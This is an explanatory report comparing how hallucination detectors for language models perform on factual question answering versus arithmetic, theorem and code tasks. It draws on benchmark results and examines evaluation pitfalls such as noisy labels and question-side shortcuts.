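# Why hallucination detectors that work on question answering often fail on tasks requiring inference

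## What does a hallucination detector measure, and what counts as inference?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model picks each token from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text so far. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Models give wrong dates, add details to a summary that aren't in the original document, and get sums wrong, usually in the same fluent prose as their correct answers. Researchers call such outputs hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination, so that a person or a program can check the riskiest outputs or hold them back.

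Researchers developed many of these detectors on short factual questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, lists the data behind each detector's original results. Only three of the 16 detectors have a mathematics dataset listed. Most of the other data is trivia, reading comprehension and exam questions about facts. Good performance on such material may not carry over to tasks where the model has to work out the answer. In results so far, some detectors perform much worse on mathematics and logic, while others don't.

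### Three ways of being wrong

The term "hallucination" comes from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term also came to cover false statements about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and gives an example of the resulting confusion. A passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if judged against the passage but correct if judged against the real world.

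Their remedy is to first specify the document, database or body of facts that determines what is true, along with a rule for which source takes priority when two conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if any claim is false. Most detector research uses a broader definition, in which a hallucination is fluent output that is false, unsupported by the given source, or not implied by the given premises.

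A false fact is the simplest case. A model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when Jon Fosse did.

An unsupported claim may well be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a model that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. The stricter rule of Liu and colleagues would class that claim as unknown, so the answer would not count as a hallucination, though it would under the wider definition.

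A conclusion that the premises do not imply is harder to spot. In one exam question from *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020), David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack. These premises do not imply that Jack earns more than Mark, although that conclusion is tempting, might be true, and contradicts nothing in the passage. The error is in the step from the premises to the conclusion, so looking up facts about Jack would not reveal it.

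Surveys classify this kind of error as "logical inconsistency" but define the category differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) limits it to contradictions between reasoning steps, or between the steps and the final answer. Alansari and Luqman give the example of an arithmetic error, in which a model calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50 instead of 30. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) includes such errors on the grounds that a problem's premises serve as a source document.

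### Where inference begins

Two questions show the difference between remembering an answer and deriving one. The first, from *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), is "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" The answer, Jack Higgins, appears in a single sentence of an encyclopedia, and a model either learned it in training or did not. This is factual question answering, a task whose answer is a stored or stated fact.

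The second comes from GSM8K, a dataset introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. She got 68 gallons yesterday morning, 82 in the evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some, has 24 gallons left, and charges $3.50 a gallon. How much did she earn? This morning's milk was 50 gallons, which brings the total to 200, so she sold 176 gallons and earned $616. The answer can't be looked up, but the question contains every fact needed to work it out, and an error at any step makes the answer wrong. This is an inference task, meaning that the answer must be derived from facts or premises.

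Some question answering falls outside the first kind of task. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected yes-or-no questions like the one in their title. Answering it requires looking up when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then comparing the two dates. They call the look-ups retrieval steps and the comparison an operation, meaning a logical function of earlier answers. Some of their questions rest on common sense, such as whether Texas grows more watermelons than Antarctica. Hardly any text states the answer, but anyone who knows the two climates can work it out.

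Their distinction makes a decent test for inference: a task requires it if at least one step operates on earlier answers, and doesn't if every step is a look-up. By this test, some datasets contain both kinds of task. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents a collection of "multi-hop" questions, which draw on more than one document. "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" takes two look-ups, first Thom Yorke and then his birthday, and nothing is done with the first answer except to use it in the second look-up. Asking whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams takes two look-ups and a comparison.

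TriviaQA is a fair stand-in for factual recall, though not a pure test of it. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 questions alongside their Wikipedia evidence and found that 40% needed information from several sentences. Yang and colleagues reply that a few nearby sentences in one paragraph are enough for most of the questions. They can both be right, and gathering facts from several sentences is not yet reasoning about them. An average over question-answering datasets is a worse stand-in for recall. The one in *OpenHalDet* covers eight datasets, including HotpotQA and a set of commonsense questions, and *OpenHalDet* warns that question answering is "not a homogeneous task". The gap between that average and a mathematics score is therefore not a clean measure of the difference between recall and inference.

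Seven datasets recur in research on the gap:

- **TriviaQA:** about 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, with evidence documents gathered afterwards.
- **TruthfulQA:** 817 questions built around popular misconceptions, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*; "I don't know" counts as truthful.
- **GSM8K:** 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps.
- **MATH:** 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021).
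- **DROP:** about 96,000 questions that require adding, counting or sorting things mentioned in a paragraph, by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*.
- **HotpotQA:** about 113,000 questions written from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.
- **LogiQA:** 8,678 four-choice logic questions from China's civil service examination.

### What the detectors use

Detectors fall into five families, which differ in the evidence they use and in how much access to the model they need.

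Token-probability detectors use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. The standard example is perplexity. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, it equals exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ), the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has a perplexity of about 1.49, and if every token has probability 1, the perplexity is 1. The detector treats higher perplexity as a higher risk of hallucination. It needs only one answer and no training, but the model's provider has to expose the probabilities.

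A sampling-based detector asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Li and colleagues draw five extra answers per question. The simplest versions compare the wording of the answers, and others check whether the answers contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning before measuring disagreement. Several of these methods use only the model's text, so they work on commercial models whose internals are closed, though generating the extra answers takes more computation.

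Another detector uses the model's stated confidence. In the *OpenHalDet* version, the prompt shows the model its answer and asks for a number between 0 and 1. The risk score is 1 minus that number, or 0.5 if the reply contains no usable number. This method also needs only text. A related method asks the model whether its answer is true or false and uses the probability of "false" as the score, which requires access to token probabilities.

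A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's hidden states whether its output is right. Hidden states are the long vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it reads and writes text. To train a probe, researchers typically collect a few thousand answers, mark each as right or wrong, and fit the classifier to the hidden states behind them. Probes need more access to the model than any other family of detectors. Anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can read its hidden states and build a probe, but a customer who only sends prompts to a company's server can't.

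Evidence-based detectors check whether a source text supports a model's claims, without examining the model itself. The source may be the document the model was summarising or a text the detector retrieves. If an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and the summary says the company beat it, comparing the two texts should reveal the error. Alansari and Luqman consider retrieval-based checking effective against factual hallucinations but very sensitive to the quality of the outside source.

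### How researchers score a detector

Researchers test a detector on outputs already marked right or wrong. *OpenHalDet* uses another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each output with reference answers and label it correct, a hallucination or an abstention, then discards the abstentions. The detector has to predict whether an answer fails to match the reference, so philosophical distinctions between kinds of error mostly disappear.

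In mathematics, a label based on the final answer can be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a solution can reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and such a label will mark it correct. The reference answer can also be wrong. In one sample problem from their paper, Tina buys 36 sodas for six people. Three drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, for a total of 22, which leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 and gives 11, so a model that answered 14 would be marked wrong. They estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, which matters little when testing a weak model. But if a model misses only 4% of the problems, such errors could account for up to half of its recorded mistakes.

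Given the labels, the usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a detector scores three wrong answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one scores higher in five (all but 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

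AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine where to set the threshold for flagging an answer. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 flags two of the three wrong answers and no right ones, while a threshold of 0.25 flags all three wrong answers and one right one. A score of 0.9 also doesn't have to mean a 90% chance of error.

Detectors that learn from examples, above all probes, can be tested on separate questions from the dataset they were trained on, or on a different kind of task. Li and colleagues do the first, using 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. Shapiro and colleagues do the second. They train on chat, summaries, descriptions of data and question answering, then test on reasoning tasks, although they used some reasoning data to choose the final version of their detector. Transfer is how well a detector works on a kind of task it wasn't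 trained on.

The possible causes of a poor result depend on the design. If a probe trained on GSM8K fails on fresh GSM8K problems, either the hidden states contain little usable information about the error or the probe is too crude to find it. If a probe trained on TriviaQA fails on GSM8K, the information may be there in a form the probe did not learn to recognise from trivia, and training on some arithmetic might fix the problem. Perplexity is computed without training on labelled examples, so poor transfer cannot explain a lower AUROC on mathematics than on trivia. The cause has to be the signal itself or the mix of answers in the two test sets.

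## How large is the gap, and which detectors show it?

Most hallucination detectors rank answers less accurately on GSM8K than on TriviaQA. Across the four main models in *OpenHalDet*, AUROC is about 0.10 lower on average. But the gap may disappear or change sign with a different factual dataset or a different inference task. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, which seem at first to contradict each other.

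### The claim of opposite failures

*Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (Song, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two main approaches to detection have opposite weaknesses. Some detectors read internal signals such as hidden states, token probabilities or semantic entropy. These signals track how certain the model is, so on this argument they miss logical errors that the model makes with full confidence. Other detectors check the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. They can catch these logical errors but will accept a coherent argument that starts from a false fact.

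To test this, Song and colleagues ran five existing detectors on two open models of about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. Two stronger language models judged every answer independently, and human experts settled the disagreements. These are the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Detector | What it uses | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
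| SAPLMA | probe trained on labelled answers | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| HaloScope | hidden states of unlabelled answers | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | disagreement in meaning | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT | disagreement between sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| V-STaR | verifier trained to judge solutions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), the least obvious of the five detectors, learns from a model's answers without anyone marking them right or wrong. Du and colleagues take the hidden state fᵢ at the last token of each answer, subtract the average over all answers, and find the direction v₁ along which the resulting vectors spread out the most. Each answer gets the score ζᵢ = ⟨fᵢ, v₁⟩², which is large if the answer lies far out along that direction. (The full version averages over several directions.) They assume that most answers are true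 and sit near the centre, with hallucinations further out. They provisionally label answers above a threshold "hallucination" and the rest "true", then train a small neural network on those labels. They tested the method on four question-answering datasets but not on mathematics, so GSM8K was a new kind of task for it.

Three of the detectors fit the claim. From TriviaQA to GSM8K, semantic entropy falls from 0.76 to 0.58 and HaloScope from 0.82 to 0.70, while V-STaR rises from 0.71 to 0.77. SAPLMA, the plainest example of a probe in the study, doesn't fit because it scores only about 0.6 on every dataset, including the factual ones. SelfCheckGPT doesn't fit either, because its score on GSM8K arithmetic (0.68) lies between its scores on the two factual datasets and is much higher than its score on TruthfulQA (0.55).

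"Failure" is also a strong word for some of these scores. HaloScope has the second-best GSM8K score of the five, and V-STaR beats SAPLMA on trivia by almost 0.09. V-STaR is also the only detector in the comparison that checks reasoning, so any conclusion about that kind of detector rests on a single method. The scores do support the narrower but useful claim that a detector's rank on trivia is a poor guide to its rank on arithmetic. Song and colleagues then combine both kinds of signal in a new detector, which outscores all five on each dataset.

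Llama-2-7B-chat shows a similar pattern, but some of its scores may be reused from an earlier paper. The SelfCheckGPT and HaloScope scores on both factual datasets, and the semantic entropy score on TruthfulQA, match to the last digit those that Du and colleagues reported for the same model, which is unlikely if the runs were independent. Du and colleagues marked answers differently from Song and colleagues, calling an answer true if an automatic measure of text similarity put it close enough to the reference. If Song and colleagues reused the factual scores and ran only GSM8K themselves, the Llama-2 gap mixes two ways of marking answers. The Qwen2.5-7B scores are better evidence because they have no counterpart in the earlier paper.

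### A benchmark with higher scores on mathematics

Li and colleagues ran their 16 detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They saved each model's answers and tested every detector on the same answers and labels. They sorted the detectors by the access each needs. Black-box detectors need only text, gray-box detectors also use token probabilities, and white-box detectors read hidden states or other internal signals.

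On Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models, all three groups of detectors average higher on mathematics than on question answering. On Llama-3.1-8B, white-box and black-box detectors both average 0.74 on mathematics and 0.70 on question answering, and gray-box detectors average 0.72 and 0.68. On Llama-3.2-3B, only the white-box group does better on mathematics, and only slightly. These averages alone would suggest that detectors generally work better on mathematics, the opposite of the gap this report describes.

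Semantic entropy is the clearest exception. On Llama-3.1-8B, its score drops from 0.63 on question answering to 0.51 on mathematics, barely better than guessing.

The "mathematics" average covers only school arithmetic, from GSM8K and SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. Results are quite different on other kinds of inference. SelfCheck-NLI, a version of SelfCheckGPT, splits the model's answer into sentences and uses a smaller language model to estimate how strongly each sampled answer contradicts each sentence. It averages those estimates over the samples and uses the highest sentence average as the score. On Llama-3.1-8B, this detector gets 0.74 on question answering and 0.81 on mathematics, but only 0.53 on TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem from mathematics or science, and 0.55 on writing short Python programs.

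The difficulty of TheoremQA can't fully explain the gap, because MIND, a small neural network that reads hidden states from the model's last layer, scores between 0.79 and 0.81 on it with all four models. Many detectors score lower than that on ordinary question answering.

However, MIND has a large advantage because Li and colleagues train each probe on the same dataset they test it on. Its result is evidence that the hidden states contain useful information about errors on TheoremQA, but not that a probe trained on trivia could find it.

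### Taking the averages apart

*OpenHalDet* computes its question-answering average from eight datasets, of which TriviaQA is the easiest for every group of detectors on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the black-box, gray-box and white-box groups score 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76 on TriviaQA. They score 0.66, 0.71 and 0.65 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set of everyday reasoning questions, and 0.59, 0.61 and 0.66 on HotpotQA. Averaging such scores gives a middling result, which detectors can easily exceed on mathematics.

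The gap reappears when GSM8K is compared with TriviaQA alone. All three groups score lower on GSM8K on all four models, by 0.03 to 0.16. Li and colleagues tested 17 detectors (if the two versions of SelfCheckGPT count separately) on four models, and the score falls in 57 of the 68 comparisons. Song and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. Most of the apparent contradiction between the studies comes from comparing one trivia dataset with an average that includes much harder material, though differences in how they tested the detectors also matter.

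The table shows the AUROC of seven of the detectors on six tasks. Each cell lists Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen3-14B second. "Self-evaluation" is the model's true-or-false judgment of its own answer, and the code column averages two datasets of Python problems.

| Detector | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | TheoremQA | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
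| Self-evaluation | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.57 |
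| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| MIND (probe) | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.54 |

For each test set, Li and colleagues choose which end of a detector's scale counts as risky, so no score can fall below 0.50. A detector that scores 0.52 may therefore be slightly worse than chance when its scale is read in the intended direction.

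The gap is most reliable for semantic entropy. Its score falls by 0.17 to 0.29 from TriviaQA to GSM8K on each of the four models, ending between 0.50 and 0.55. Song and colleagues found a drop of 0.17 on Qwen2.5-7B, but they cite a paper on semantic entropy *probes* for this method, so it is unclear which version they tested. A probe estimates semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, without resampling, and its results can be quite different. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's score falls from 0.90 to 0.79, still far above the sampled version's 0.52.

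The trained probes' losses depend much more on the model. From TriviaQA to GSM8K, SAPLMA loses 0.09 on Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.01 on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.02 on Qwen3-8B and 0.26 on Qwen3-14B. SelfCheck-NLI's loss varies similarly, from 0.02 on the smallest Llama to 0.29 on Qwen3-14B. Since each detector is the same across models, the detector alone can't explain this variation.

HaloScope is hard to compare across the studies. Song and colleagues report a score of 0.82 on TriviaQA, while Li and colleagues report 0.59 with Qwen3-8B and 0.54 with Qwen3-14B. The two Qwen3 scores are already close to chance, which leaves little room for a drop on arithmetic. There, the score falls by 0.03 with Qwen3-8B and rises by 0.02 with Qwen3-14B. The Llama results can't clarify the comparison, because the printed HaloScope scores for the two Llama models are identical on nine of the 17 datasets, which looks like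 a copying error.

The comparison changes a good deal when TruthfulQA replaces TriviaQA as the factual dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, the three groups of detectors score 0.64, 0.55 and 0.67 on TruthfulQA, and all three score higher on GSM8K. The same is true with Llama-3.2-3B, while results with the Qwen3 models are mixed. Detectors therefore do not always perform better on factual questions than on tasks requiring inference. The low scores on TruthfulQA aren't surprising, because a model can repeat a popular misconception as confidently as a fact.

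With Llama-3.1-8B, six of the seven detectors in the table do worse on HotpotQA than on GSM8K, even though many HotpotQA questions need only look-ups and the prompts in *OpenHalDet* include the documents, so the model doesn't have to remember anything. On the same model, all three groups of detectors get their lowest average of any task category on one-sentence news summaries, between 0.58 and 0.60. Choosing the right software tool for a request and writing the call to it, by contrast, is among the easiest tasks for the probes. SAPLMA scores 0.93 there and MIND 0.92, although the correct call isn't a stored fact that the model could recall.

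### How firm are these numbers?

Some of the test sets are small. Li and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for one model, Llama-3.2-3B, computed by repeatedly resampling the test answers. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 answers, the interval for perplexity runs from 0.81 to 0.85. On SVAMP, with 140 answers, it runs from 0.52 to 0.77. On HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, with 33 answers, it runs from 0.30 to 0.77. They report no intervals for GSM8K. The intervals don't account for variation from regenerating the answers or retraining the probes.

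The number of wrong answers can matter more than the total number of answers. Allowing for rounding, 16 of the 17 SVAMP scores for Qwen3-14B are multiples of 1/675, which fits five wrong and 135 right answers, since these would form 675 pairs. If the model got only five problems wrong, each of them determines a fifth of the score. The SVAMP scores, including a nearly perfect 0.998 for self-evaluation, raise the model's mathematics average. Without SVAMP, the black-box, gray-box and white-box groups score 0.59, 0.65 and 0.61 on GSM8K, against 0.62, 0.65 and 0.67 on question answering. The detectors' apparent advantage on mathematics for this model therefore comes mostly from SVAMP, where the problems are easy and the model may have got only five wrong.

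For the same reason, differences of a few hundredths in the table deserve little weight. A fall from 0.92 to 0.53 between TriviaQA and TheoremQA deserves more, as does a loss that recurs on four models.

### What kind of detector, and what kind of inference?

Together, the two studies suggest that the size of the gap depends on the detector, the model that wrote the answers and the kind of inference the task requires. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) likewise found in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that the ranking of individual detectors changes considerably from one dataset to another.

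Detectors that read a model's hidden states don't always do worse on inference tasks than on question answering. In baseline runs on Qwen3-8B from *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026), a supervised probe of the hidden states falls from 0.76 on TruthfulQA to 0.58 on 500 problems selected from MATH. EigenScore, which measures how far the hidden states of several sampled answers spread apart, rises from 0.68 to 0.77 on the same datasets. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), some hidden-state statistics reach 0.92 on the most severe mathematical errors, while the best one for history reaches 0.75.

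The evidence against sampling-based detectors is more consistent, with exceptions such as SelfCheck-NLI on GSM8K. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that three sampling-based detectors, including semantic entropy, perform worse on reasoning tasks than on short questions.

How well newer detectors perform also depends on the model. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) tests a detector that uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. The detector scores above 0.83 on TriviaQA with all three models tested, but its GSM8K scores are high for a Qwen3 model and only moderate for Llama and Mistral.

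Arithmetic may not be the hardest case for detectors. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a detector that perturbs keywords still scores 0.74 to 0.76 on GSM8K, its weakest benchmark. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), several standard detectors do little better than guessing when Llama-3.1-8B has to compare facts it already knows.

### Larger models

All the mathematics results in the two main studies come from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Within that range, the gap isn't reliably smaller for larger models. The average drop from TriviaQA to GSM8K is about 0.09 on both Llama models. In the Qwen3 family, it doubles from 0.07 at 8 billion parameters to 0.14 at 14 billion, though the larger model may have made too few mistakes on GSM8K for a precise comparison.

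Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, but only on five question-answering datasets and two code datasets. MBPP, the larger code dataset, is the best available stand-in for inference, since the model has to write a program that meets a description. From TriviaQA to MBPP, the black-box group's score falls from 0.75 to 0.64, the gray-box group's from 0.77 to 0.68, and the white-box group's from 0.73 to 0.68.

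Those losses are smaller than on Llama-3.1-8B, where the same groups lose between 0.13 and 0.21. The gap is smaller partly because the detectors do better on code, but also because they do worse on trivia. SelfCheck-NLI drops the most on trivia, scoring 0.92 on TriviaQA with the 8B model and 0.72 with the 70B model. The strongest detectors lose less on the large model. MIND scores 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on MBPP, and self-evaluation scores 0.86 and 0.78.

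Neither study tested a commercial model, and the 70-billion-parameter runs include no arithmetic or theorem questions. The largest model tested on mathematics in either study is Qwen3-14B, which also has the widest gap of the four models in *OpenHalDet*.

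## How much of the gap comes from the way detectors are tested?

Detectors' AUROC is on average about 0.10 lower on GSM8K than on TriviaQA, which may be because tests score them too high on factual questions, too low on arithmetic, or both. The evidence for inflated factual scores is fairly strong, although little of it concerns TriviaQA itself. The case that arithmetic scores are too low rests less on experiments than on how AUROC behaves when labels are wrong or errors are rare.

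### Recognising the task instead of the error

RAGTruth is a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six models, in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. The tasks are answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured list of its details. ReDeEP, one of the leading detectors on this collection, combines how much attention the model gives to the supplied text with how strongly its stored knowledge changes the output. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, broke ReDeEP's score down by task. With Llama-2-7B, it scores 0.73 on the whole collection but only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions.

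A detector's AUROC across all tasks combined can be higher than its AUROC on any single task, because the combined score also compares answers from different tasks, and business descriptions are wrong far more often than the rest. The published precision and recall are consistent with a test set of 150 answers per task, with 123 wrong descriptions, 52 wrong answers to questions and 51 wrong summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the content of the answer and labels every business description a hallucination and everything else correct. On those counts, the rule catches 123 of the 226 wrong outputs (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 right ones (12%), so its AUROC is (1 + 0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71. That is about 0.02 below ReDeEP and slightly above SAPLMA.

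A trained detector could easily learn the same rule, since a simple probe of the hidden states picked out the business-description prompts without error. When each task was scored separately to remove this effect, a plain logistic regression on the hidden states reached between 0.64 and 0.69, ahead of ReDeEP on all three tasks. So the hidden states carry some information about errors, but much less than the pooled scores suggest.

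Five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth lost almost all their ability to detect errors on new data, scoring between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Training only on the question-answering part of RAGTruth didn't help. Humans labelled RAGTruth and a language model labelled the SQuAD answers, so the definition of an error changed along with the questions, which makes the test a bit less clean. Still, the questions in both datasets are mostly about things that a passage states. If detectors can fail when moved between two datasets this similar, their failure when moved from trivia to arithmetic is weak evidence that inference is the problem.

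Li and colleagues train and test each probe on the same dataset, so neither mixed tasks nor poor transfer between datasets can explain the gap they found between TriviaQA and GSM8K.

### What the question gives away

Even a dataset with only one task can contain clues that are unrelated to the model's state. To measure these clues, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, had Llama-3-8B answer factual questions and marked each answer right or wrong. They then fed the same questions to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict which ones Llama had got right. Because sBERT holds little knowledge and has no access to Llama, any success the classifier has must come from the question. They subtracted its score from that of an ordinary probe of Llama's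 hidden states just before the answer begins, and used the difference to estimate how much the probe had learned about Llama itself.

On ParaRel, a set of simple facts such as a person's field of work, the question alone gives an AUROC of 0.83. The probe gets 0.89, only 0.06 higher. On five other datasets, the question alone gives between 0.67 and 0.70.

A classifier can score well without any information about what the model knows, because some types of question are more likely than others to have their answers labeled wrong. In the Mintaka dataset, Llama gets 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of questions with numerical answers. ParaRel lists physics as Daniel Bernoulli's only field, so the answer "mathematics" is labeled wrong, although he worked in that too. A classifier can learn that answers to questions about someone's field are often labeled wrong.

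When Seo and colleagues tested on subject areas absent from the training data, the question-only score on ParaRel fell to 0.58 and the probe's fell to 0.70, which doubled the difference between them. That difference is only a rough guide, because AUROC scores aren't additive and a probe that starts from 0.83 has little room to improve. Knowing which kinds of question the model gets wrong is also useful to someone who will keep asking the same kinds.

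Some of SAPLMA's 0.92 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B may therefore come from clues in the questions. But perplexity requires no training, so it can't learn such shortcuts from labels, yet its score on that model also falls, from 0.91 to 0.77. Arithmetic problems presumably have clues of their own, since a problem with eight steps offers more chances for error than one with two. Seo and colleagues tested neither TriviaQA nor mathematics, and they warn against assuming their findings apply to multi-step reasoning.

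### Labels made by counting shared words

Many studies of question answering label answers with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. An answer that scores below 0.3 typically counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "Jack Higgins", the wrong answer "Jack London" shares one of its two words and scores 0.5, so it counts as correct. The correct answer "The Eagle Has Landed is a 1975 novel by the author Jack Higgins" shares two of its 13 words and scores 2 × 2/(13 + 2) = 0.27, so it counts as a hallucination.

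*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares hallucination labels based on ROUGE with those from GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge. In a sample of 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, human annotators confirmed 40% of the hallucinations that ROUGE flagged and 74% of those that the judge flagged.

The choice of label changes which detector looks best. With Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, perplexity falls from 0.85 under ROUGE labels to 0.58 under the judge's labels. (The paper's headline figure of 45.9% divides this drop by the lower score; dividing by the starting score gives 31%.) Semantic entropy falls less, from 0.84 to 0.73, and moves from fourth to first among six detectors. ROUGE doesn't always inflate scores. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, switching to the judge's labels raises semantic entropy from 0.77 to 0.83 and perplexity from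 0.73 to 0.79.

ROUGE penalises long answers, so any detector that tracks length scores better when ROUGE supplies the labels. EigenScore's correlation with length, for example, is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. But length is still fairly useful under the judge's labels. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers scores 0.72 with Llama and 0.71 with Mistral across three datasets, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

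Both main studies of the gap used language models as judges, so word overlap can't explain most of their results. The exception is the Llama-2 scores that Song and colleagues may have reused from the HaloScope paper, which relied on text similarity. Answer length is harder to rule out. Li and colleagues include a detector called length-normalised entropy, but the formula they give averages over samples, not tokens, so longer solutions would tend to get higher risk scores whether or not they are wrong. This detector reaches 0.76 on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, but without a length baseline it is hard to tell how much of that score is due to length.

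### Why arithmetic scores may be too low

Wrong labels have a predictable effect if they are unrelated to the detector's scores. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a fraction *b* of those labelled right are really wrong. Then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Every detector's result moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) derives this shift and adds that it should preserve the ranking of detectors on average.

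The formula shows that even a small share of faulty reference answers in GSM8K can noticeably lower a detector's measured AUROC. If 2% of the problems are faulty, which is the upper limit, up to an eighth of the recorded mistakes would be false for a model that misses 16% of problems, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.85. For a model that misses only 4%, the same detector could score as little as 0.70. TriviaQA has bad labels too, but bad labels lower the measured AUROC more when a model makes fewer real errors. This may partly explain why Qwen3-14B has the widest gap of the four models.

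When a solution reaches the right number by wrong steps, a detector that responds to the faulty step loses points. This error isn't random, so it can change the ranking of detectors as well as their scores, and it most hurts those designed to check reasoning. *DRIFT* (2026) points out the opposite problem, that intermediate steps may mention the correct answer, which can mislead a rule that only searches the text for it.

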